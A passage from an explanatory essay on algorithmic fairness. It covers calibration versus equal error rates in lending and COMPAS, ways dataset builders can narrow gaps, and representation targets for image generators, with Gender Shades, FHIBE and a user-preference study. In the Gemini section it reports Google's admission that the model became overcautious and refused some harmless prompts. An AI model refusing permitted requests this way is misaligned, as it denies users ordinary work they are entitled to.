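| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| All mistakes | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Hedden considers the program perfectly fair because nobody could predict better and it ignores which room a person is in. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, even though the base rates are equal. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because a label of 60% means the same thing in both rooms. He concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

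Hedden still accepts, as Hellman does, that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. He also thinks calibration is probably not enough, and Corbett-Davies and Goel explain why. Suppose 40% of the residents of a poor district repay their loans, whichever group they belong to, and most members of B live there. A lender that scores people only by district can give everyone there a calibrated score of 40% and refuse them all, without looking at the incomes that would show which of them could repay.

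### People are not coins

One objection to Hedden is that his example of the rooms leaves out history. A reply, described in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that the example doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today. On this view, the criteria aren't necessary everywhere, but they may be necessary for some of the most common systems. A lender, for example, can't read a borrower's chance of repaying from a label. It has to choose which facts to collect, and it may have better facts about one group than about the other.

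The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several arguments of this kind. David Gray Grant points out that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable borrower from a poor district has trouble proving their reliability. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its user could improve it for that group without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. Babic and Johnson King (2025) think fairness requires equal care for each group, and treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives across groups as initial evidence of unequal care.

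Lazar and Stone's test seems the most useful of these because it depends on whether the model could be improved. The lender fails if an affordable check of income records would let it recognise more of B's good applicants. If nothing available would help, the gap is a weaker reason to criticise the model, though it may still be a reason to change who bears the cost.

Other critics question calibration itself. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) rejects the common claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. Her reason is that each person belongs to many groups.

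| Repaid | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Group B | 25 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Both groups | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60 of 100 |

The score is calibrated for A and B, and for men and women, but it is far too low for men from B and far too high for women from B. The lender could also check all four combinations of group and sex, but the score could still be miscalibrated by age or occupation. Hu notes that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every possible group, since one can always define a group that contains only the people it gets wrong.

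A defender of calibration can answer that nobody cares about such an artificial group, and that checking socially important groups is enough. That is a sensible rule for an audit, but it doesn't support the claim about what an individual's score means, because the groups that matter socially may not be the ones that best predict whether that person will repay. Hu also argues that the same problem affects every attempt to derive fairness for individuals from group statistics.

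Some philosophers have tried to make the criteria compatible. Fabian Beigang proposes comparing people who are alike in every respect except the protected attribute. Matching people this way could remove the difference in base rates, and therefore the conflict between the criteria. But if members of B earn less because of discrimination, matching them with people from A on the same income leaves that discrimination out of the comparison. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) instead replace calibration with a weaker criterion called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, which can hold alongside equalised odds even in non-trivial cases.

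Recent work also casts doubt on whether statistics can settle what is fair. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a predictive system with one that uses cameras. Both systems' error rates differ by race, but the paper argues that the systems differ morally. One plausible reason is that a camera records an offence as it happens, while a prediction relies on records that past injustice may have influenced. Hardt and colleagues had already proved a related limit, that two situations can have identical statistics for groups, predictions and outcomes but differ in their causes and in what we intuitively consider fair.

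Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He thinks a model's statistical properties have at best an unclear connection to what happens to people, so critics should study the organisation that uses the model. By contrast, Hinsch (2026) argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion, as long as one keeps it separate from distributive justice.

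Narayanan's point matters for a program such as COMPAS, because a judge can ignore its score. It matters less for a lender whose software refuses people automatically. There, a false negative rate of 20% means the software refuses one in five creditworthy applicants.

### What a dataset builder can do

To narrow a gap in error rates, a dataset builder can change the mix of records, collect more of them, or gather better information about each person.

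Changing the mix of records takes the least work, but it worsens calibration. Suppose the builder counts each repayer from B as 7/3 of a record, so that B's 150 repayers weigh as much as its 350 defaulters. A model that has the group column will then overstate the odds of repayment for everyone in B by a factor of 7/3. A true chance of 30% becomes a score of 50%, and a true chance of 60% becomes 78%.

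With a cut-off of 50%, the lender now approves anyone from B whose true chance of repaying is at least 30%. More of B's applicants who would repay get loans, and so do more who would default. A score of 50% now means a 50% chance of repaying for applicants from A but a 30% chance for those from B. The builder can restore calibration by dividing B's odds by 7/3, but if the cut-off stays at 50%, this also cancels the extra approvals.

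If the lender wants to approve more people from B, it would be more honest to keep the accurate scores and openly set a separate cut-off for B. Anyone reading the scores could then still trust them. However, the law may forbid a separate cut-off.

Collecting more records helps when a model does badly because it was trained on too few examples, as with face analysis programs whose training data included few dark-skinned faces. It can also show that a feature means different things in different groups. Hellman suggests that unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people. More records usually improve calibration in the group concerned, but they can't remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, because they don't change the group's true base rate.

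The model must also be able to use what the extra records show. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men with a high-risk score were arrested again within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with a high-risk score. A court that treats the score as equally reliable for both sexes will be too harsh on women. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some places, including Wisconsin, therefore use separate tools for men and women. A builder committed to blindness could not do this.

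Better features are the most promising choice because they can reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose the lender adds records of rent payments, and the model now approves 240 of A's 250 good applicants and 144 of B's 150. It also approves 10 defaulters from A and 6 from B. The true positive rate and PPV are 96% in both groups. The false positive rate is 4% for A and 1.7% for B, so the gap has shrunk from 11.4 points to 2.3.

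Even then, A's false positive rate is 2.33 times B's, as before. By the identity, this ratio depends only on the base rates when both groups have the same TPR and PPV. An auditor would therefore find no improvement in the ratio of the two rates but a large improvement in the difference between them. The difference is the better guide here because it reflects how many people the gap affects.

Finally, the builder needs outcomes for people the model would refuse. The lender's old records include these outcomes, but once the lender uses the model, it will learn only whether the people it approved repaid. It can still check predictive parity, but it can't check the model's true or false positive rate unless it also lends to some applicants the model would refuse.

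### Choosing the groups, labels and costs

Someone has to choose which groups should have equal error rates, even though the measure looks more objective than a quota because anyone with the records can calculate it. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, discusses which groups should concern us and why. The lender might approve 75 of 75 good male applicants from B and only 45 of 75 good female ones. B's true positive rate would still be 80%, and nobody would notice that the rate for women was 60% unless they calculated it separately.

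Checking error rates for every combination of attributes leaves few people in each one. Two groups, two sexes, five age bands and two kinds of employment make 40 combinations. The file contains 400 people who repaid, an average of 10 per combination, and in a combination of that size a single decision changes the true positive rate by 10 percentage points. Someone has to decide which comparisons justify collecting more data.

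A biased target variable also makes the measured error rates wrong. Suppose a branch's late records have again made 50 repayers from B look like defaulters, and the model approves only five of them. B then has 200 good applicants, not the 150 on file, and the model approves 125 of them. Its true positive rate for B is 62.5%, but the file shows 80%, so the model appears to satisfy equal opportunity. In the COMPAS data, the label is a new arrest, so it can count innocent people as reoffenders and miss crimes that the police never solve.

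The third choice is how to weigh the harm that errors do. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and wants researchers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare instead. The same mistake can also harm one group more than another. A mistaken loan refusal may be a nuisance to someone with savings but force someone without them to borrow at a much higher rate. The philosopher Robert Long argues that a fair decision-maker should account for this by setting different cut-offs.

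Equalised odds doesn't settle how many mistakes are acceptable, either. A lender that refuses everyone meets the requirement, because its true and false positive rates are 0% in both groups.

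## Aiming for a chosen representation of groups instead

Equal error rates make sense only when a prediction can be right or wrong. If someone asks an image generator for an engineer, a picture of a woman and a picture of a man are both correct. The developer can instead set a representational goal, which specifies how much of a dataset or a model's output should depict each group, or how well it should depict them. Such a goal doesn't have to be neutral, but someone has to choose and defend it.

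### Equal shares, matching shares and equal quality

Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, surveyed research on programs that turn a written prompt into a picture. They found three kinds of goal:

- Equal shares: each group appears equally often. This is balance, applied to a model's output.
- Matching shares: the pictures mirror a stated population, such as a country's workforce.
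- Equal quality: the pictures are equally realistic and follow the prompt equally well, whichever group they show.

A developer could also show a group more often than either of the first two goals requires, for example in advertisements that draw attention to discrimination. Researchers have discussed this idea but have rarely used it as a standard for image generators.

A generator can show groups in the chosen proportions and still make worse pictures of some groups than of others. The survey mentions pictures of people with white torsos and Black limbs, and a prompt for a boy feeding a woman that produced a woman feeding a boy. Suppose a generator makes 50 pictures of male surgeons and 50 of female surgeons, and 5 of the men and 20 of the women have faults like these. The shares are equal, but a picture of a female surgeon is four times as likely to be faulty as one of a male surgeon.

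### How many engineers should be women?

One case in the survey comes from *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023), which studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures from the web. Women made up about 25% of the engineers in its training pictures but only 10% of the engineers it generated. Software classified gender from the faces, because generated people have no self-reported gender.

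The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3,675,000 people in architecture and engineering jobs in 2025, of whom 710,000 (19.3%) were women.

One simple correction is to add the word "female" to some requests before they reach the generator. If the developer adds it to a share s of requests, and the generator always produces a woman in response, the share of women becomes 10% × (1 − s) + s. The table shows the value of s that each goal requires.

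| Goal | Target share of women | Gap from 10% | Requests that need the word "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the US workforce | 19.3% | 9.3 points | 10% |
| Match the training pictures | 25% | 15 points | 17% |
| Equal split | 50% | 40 points | 44% |

The goal of equal quality isn't in the table because it doesn't specify what share each group should have. A developer who chose it would look for faults in the pictures of women instead of adding more women.

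The generated pictures show a smaller share of women than the workforce has, while the training pictures show a larger one. A dataset builder who removed pictures of women from the training set until it matched the workforce would probably move the generator's output further from the workforce goal.

The workforce figure also depends on who counts as an engineer. The bureau classifies software engineers under computing, not engineering. Adding all computer and mathematical jobs raises the share of women to 24.6%, almost the same as in the training pictures. The year matters too. Women held 17.3% of architecture and engineering jobs in 2024, although the bureau warns that the two years aren't strictly comparable.

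### Why the generator showed fewer women than its data

The survey presents the engineer case as an example of amplification, in which a model exaggerates a pattern in its training data. Seshadri and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent exaggeration came from comparing different kinds of text. Many training captions state the person's gender, while the test prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", do not. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender, but 10% of those whose captions didn't and 10% of those in the generated pictures.

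This happens because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Suppose a builder balances the data with 100 pictures each of female and male mechanics. The captions will then leave out gender for 32 of the women and 70 of the men, so a model that learns from those captions what a "mechanic" looks like will show women about 31% of the time. The builder would also have to balance the captions, for example by rewriting some of them.

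Across 62 occupations, the generated pictures were on average 12.6 percentage points further from an equal split of men and women than the training pictures. The gap fell to 4.4 points when Seshadri and colleagues used only training captions that resembled the prompts and didn't mention gender, so some amplification remains unexplained. The prompt's wording also had a large effect. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. A developer who tests only one prompt could easily correct in the wrong direction.

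### Targets and pass marks

In their survey, Smith and colleagues found that researchers seldom justify their targets. Many papers measure the distance from a 50/50 split, or from labour statistics, without explaining why matching either would be fair. Smith and colleagues suggest that researchers explain their choice of target and its trade-offs.

It also distinguishes a target from a threshold, which is the largest deviation from the target that still counts as a pass. Most of the papers set no threshold, even if they had a target. Without one, researchers can present any reduction in a gap as success, and readers can't tell whether a model that shows 42% women has met a goal of 50%.

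The number of pictures in the test also matters. Suppose the target is 50% and a model passes if women appear in 45% to 55% of its pictures. A model whose true rate is exactly 50% will fail by chance about 27% of the time if the test uses 100 pictures, but only about 0.1% of the time if it uses 1,000.

The survey reports a 2023 study by Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi in which the output for only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 percentage points of the US workforce. This is good evidence that the output didn't mirror American jobs, but a fixed 5-point margin is too loose for occupations with very few women. Women hold 4.3% of American construction and extraction jobs, so a generator that never showed a woman in one would pass. For such jobs, the test should use a smaller margin or require a minimum share of women.

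### Test sets that expose gaps

A test set has a different purpose from a training set, so it may need a different mix of people. To measure how well a program works for a group, the builder needs enough members of that group in the test set, even if few of them live where people will use the program.

Suppose a program that guesses gender from faces is wrong about 30% of darker-skinned women and 2% of everyone else. If 50 of the 1,000 people in a test set are darker-skinned women, the program makes 34 mistakes and scores 96.6%. If 250 are, it makes 90 mistakes and scores 91%. Neither score shows the problem as clearly as separate error rates for the two groups, but including more darker-skinned women makes the measured error rate for them more reliable.

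Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built a test set of faces with many darker- and lighter-skinned people of both sexes because the existing sets contained mostly lighter-skinned people. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one widely used set and 86.2% of another (Buolamwini and Gebru, *Gender Shades*, 2018). For their own set, they chose politicians from three African and three European countries whose parliaments came closest to equal numbers of men and women (MIT Media Lab, *Gender Shades*).

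They then tested commercial programs on the faces and compared error rates for all four combinations of skin type and gender. The gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men was nearly 34 percentage points, according to a case study by HKS Spotlight. Microsoft, whose program was among those tested, rebuilt its training data and reported large improvements for people with darker skin. Microsoft could see from the balanced test set what to fix, though the test set didn't make any program fairer by itself.

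The politicians hadn't agreed to take part. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* says the league no longer distributes the photographs, because European data protection law now covers many of them. A newer test set, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), uses photographs of people who consented. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) presents it as an alternative to pictures scraped from the internet. The exact counts in the table come from Particle.news' *Sony AI Releases Consent-Based Global Image Benchmark to Audit Bias*.

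| | Gender Shades | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,270 politicians from 6 countries | 1,981 paid participants from 81 countries or regions |
| Pictures | Public photographs | 10,318 photographs taken with informed consent |
| Attributes | Gender and skin type | Self-reported age, pronouns and ancestry, among others |
| Can people withdraw? | They never enrolled | Yes, they can have their pictures removed |

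FHIBE also records the camera and the surroundings. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists testing how programs perform with different equipment and lighting among the dataset's purposes. With these records, an auditor can check whether a program performs poorly on a group of people or only on dark photographs. Early tests found lower accuracy for people who use she/her pronouns.

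With self-reports, researchers also don't have to guess people's identity. But FHIBE has only about 24 people per country on average, which is too few for reliable comparisons between most countries. Its creators found it difficult and expensive to make, so smaller teams may not be able to build a similar dataset.

### Why balanced training data may not be enough

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether a balanced training set removes bias, using two collections of pictures, COCO and imSitu. They trained models to name the objects or activities in pictures of people, but not the people's gender.

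They then measured how much the answers revealed about gender:

1. They trained a second program to guess the person's gender from the model's answers. In COCO it was right 70.46% of the time, where chance would be 50%.
2. The correct labels also reveal something about gender, because men and women appear with different objects. The researchers added random mistakes to those labels until they were as inaccurate as the model, and trained another program on them. It was right 60.53% of the time.
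3. The difference, 9.93 points, is the extra information about gender that the model introduced.

Finally, they discarded pictures until men and women appeared about equally often with each object or activity, and repeated the test.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of men | 16,225 | 3,078 | 14,199 | 7,342 |
| Pictures of women | 6,601 | 3,078 | 10,102 | 7,342 |
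| Correct guesses from the model's answers | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
| Correct guesses from equally inaccurate labels | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
| Difference | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |

Balancing barely changed the difference. Wang and colleagues think this is because nobody can balance features that aren't labeled. Suppose men and women appear equally often in pictures of cooking, but children are often in those pictures too and aren't labeled. A model can learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole collection, the model will then predict "cooking" too often for women.

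Balancing did reduce how much the model's answers revealed about gender, from 70.46% to 63.22% in COCO and by much less in imSitu. But the researchers had to discard 73% of the COCO pictures, and the model became considerably worse at recognising objects. Training against an adversary without any balancing worked better, cutting the COCO difference to 4.57 points with little loss of accuracy.

### When Gemini ignored history

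In February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Users soon found that it produced racially diverse groups when asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and non-white people when asked for America's Founding Fathers (MobileSyrup, *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles*, 2024). Google turned the feature off about three weeks after launching it.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan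 said that users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get exactly that.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the biased responses were "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024). He promised changes to the company's structure, product guidelines and testing before launch.

The goal was reasonable for football players, but Google applied it too widely. A better rule would be to depict any group the prompt names, otherwise match the historical record if the prompt names a real event, and use the chosen shares only when neither applies. Some prompts would still be difficult. A picture of "a doctor in 1950" could match the doctors of one country or of the whole world, so the developer would need to set a default or have the system ask the user.

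Raghavan didn't say what shares Google had aimed for, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the tuning had missed its target or the target itself was wrong.

### What users say they want

Google could have asked users which shares they considered appropriate. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, did this with 719 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated how many out of 10 people in various roles, such as chief executives, nurses and thieves, were men or women. Nine unrelated questions helped hide the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 pictures of 10 people in one role, ranging from no women to all women, and judged which mix was appropriate.

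| Choice | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Exactly their own estimate of reality | 26% |
| All 10 people from the majority sex | 14% |
| A majority of the sex that is really in the minority | 12% |
| An equal split | 5% |

Most of the others also chose a majority of the sex that is more common in reality, and many of their choices differed from their estimates by only one person. The researchers consider 26% a minimum, since some participants may have forgotten their earlier answer. Men and women responded similarly, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes.

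This is fairly strong evidence that few Americans want an equal split in every picture. But the answers for chief executives look more like a compromise. Participants thought that 20% of chief executives were women, and on average preferred pictures in which about 34% were. They also matched the pictures to their beliefs about the real shares, which may be wrong. Women make up 33% of all American chief executives and about 10% of those at the 500 largest companies, so a developer who promises to "reflect reality" still has to choose a population.

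Richter and colleagues tested only gender, and they don't claim that users' preferences determine what is fair. They suggest that designers who depart from those preferences should say so and explain their values.

### Tokenism, misinformation and fixed categories

Critics can object that representational goals encourage tokenism, in which a developer adds a few people to satisfy a count without depicting them well. An image generator could show equal numbers of male and female engineers but always have the men explain something to the women. The survey similarly warns that a model can reach 50/50 and still serve a group badly. A developer can reduce this problem by checking who leads, who speaks and who has a recognisable face. Those checks are slower than counting, and people will disagree about some pictures.

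Another objection is that an equal split misinforms people. Someone who sees as many female engineers as male ones might conclude that engineering no longer has a shortage of women. This worry is reasonable, since studies cited by Smith and colleagues found that pictures can change people's beliefs about the real mix of a group. But the uncorrected generator also misinforms people, because it shows women at about half their real share of the workforce. The objection is a reason to match the real shares instead of showing equal ones, but it doesn't justify leaving the generator uncorrected. It is weaker when nobody would take a picture as evidence about the workforce, as with an illustration in a children's story.

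Representation goals can also entrench the categories they use. To count men and women, researchers must put each face into one of those groups, which leaves out people who are neither, and software assigns the group from appearance. Rewarding a generator for producing recognisable members of each group may even make its pictures more stereotyped, because software recognises stereotypes easily. The best reply is that nobody can find a gap between groups without some categories, as Gender Shades demonstrated. Builders can limit the damage by using self-reports when real people are involved, confining the labels to test sets where possible, and reconsidering the list of groups periodically.

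### How to state and justify a goal

A goal that others can check needs a scope, a list of groups, a target, a pass mark and a reason. Suppose a publisher uses an image generator to illustrate careers books for schools. It might aim for women to appear in 45% to 55% of 1,000 test pictures when the prompt names an occupation but no gender, date or event. It could also require that the fault rates for pictures of men and women differ by no more than 5 percentage points, and that men and women are shown leading the work about equally often.

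The publisher could justify this by saying that the books are about jobs the pupils could do in future, so today's workforce is a poor guide. It should also explain why it rejected the alternatives and admit that some pupils may overestimate how many engineers are women. A company that illustrates a report on the labour market has a good reason to choose 19.3% instead, because its readers will take the pictures as a description of the present.

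The reason for choosing a goal also determines what evidence should change it. If the publisher tested the books and found that pupils now believed half of all engineers were women, it could print the real figure beside the picture. If girls were no more interested in engineering after reading the books, the case for an equal split would be weaker.
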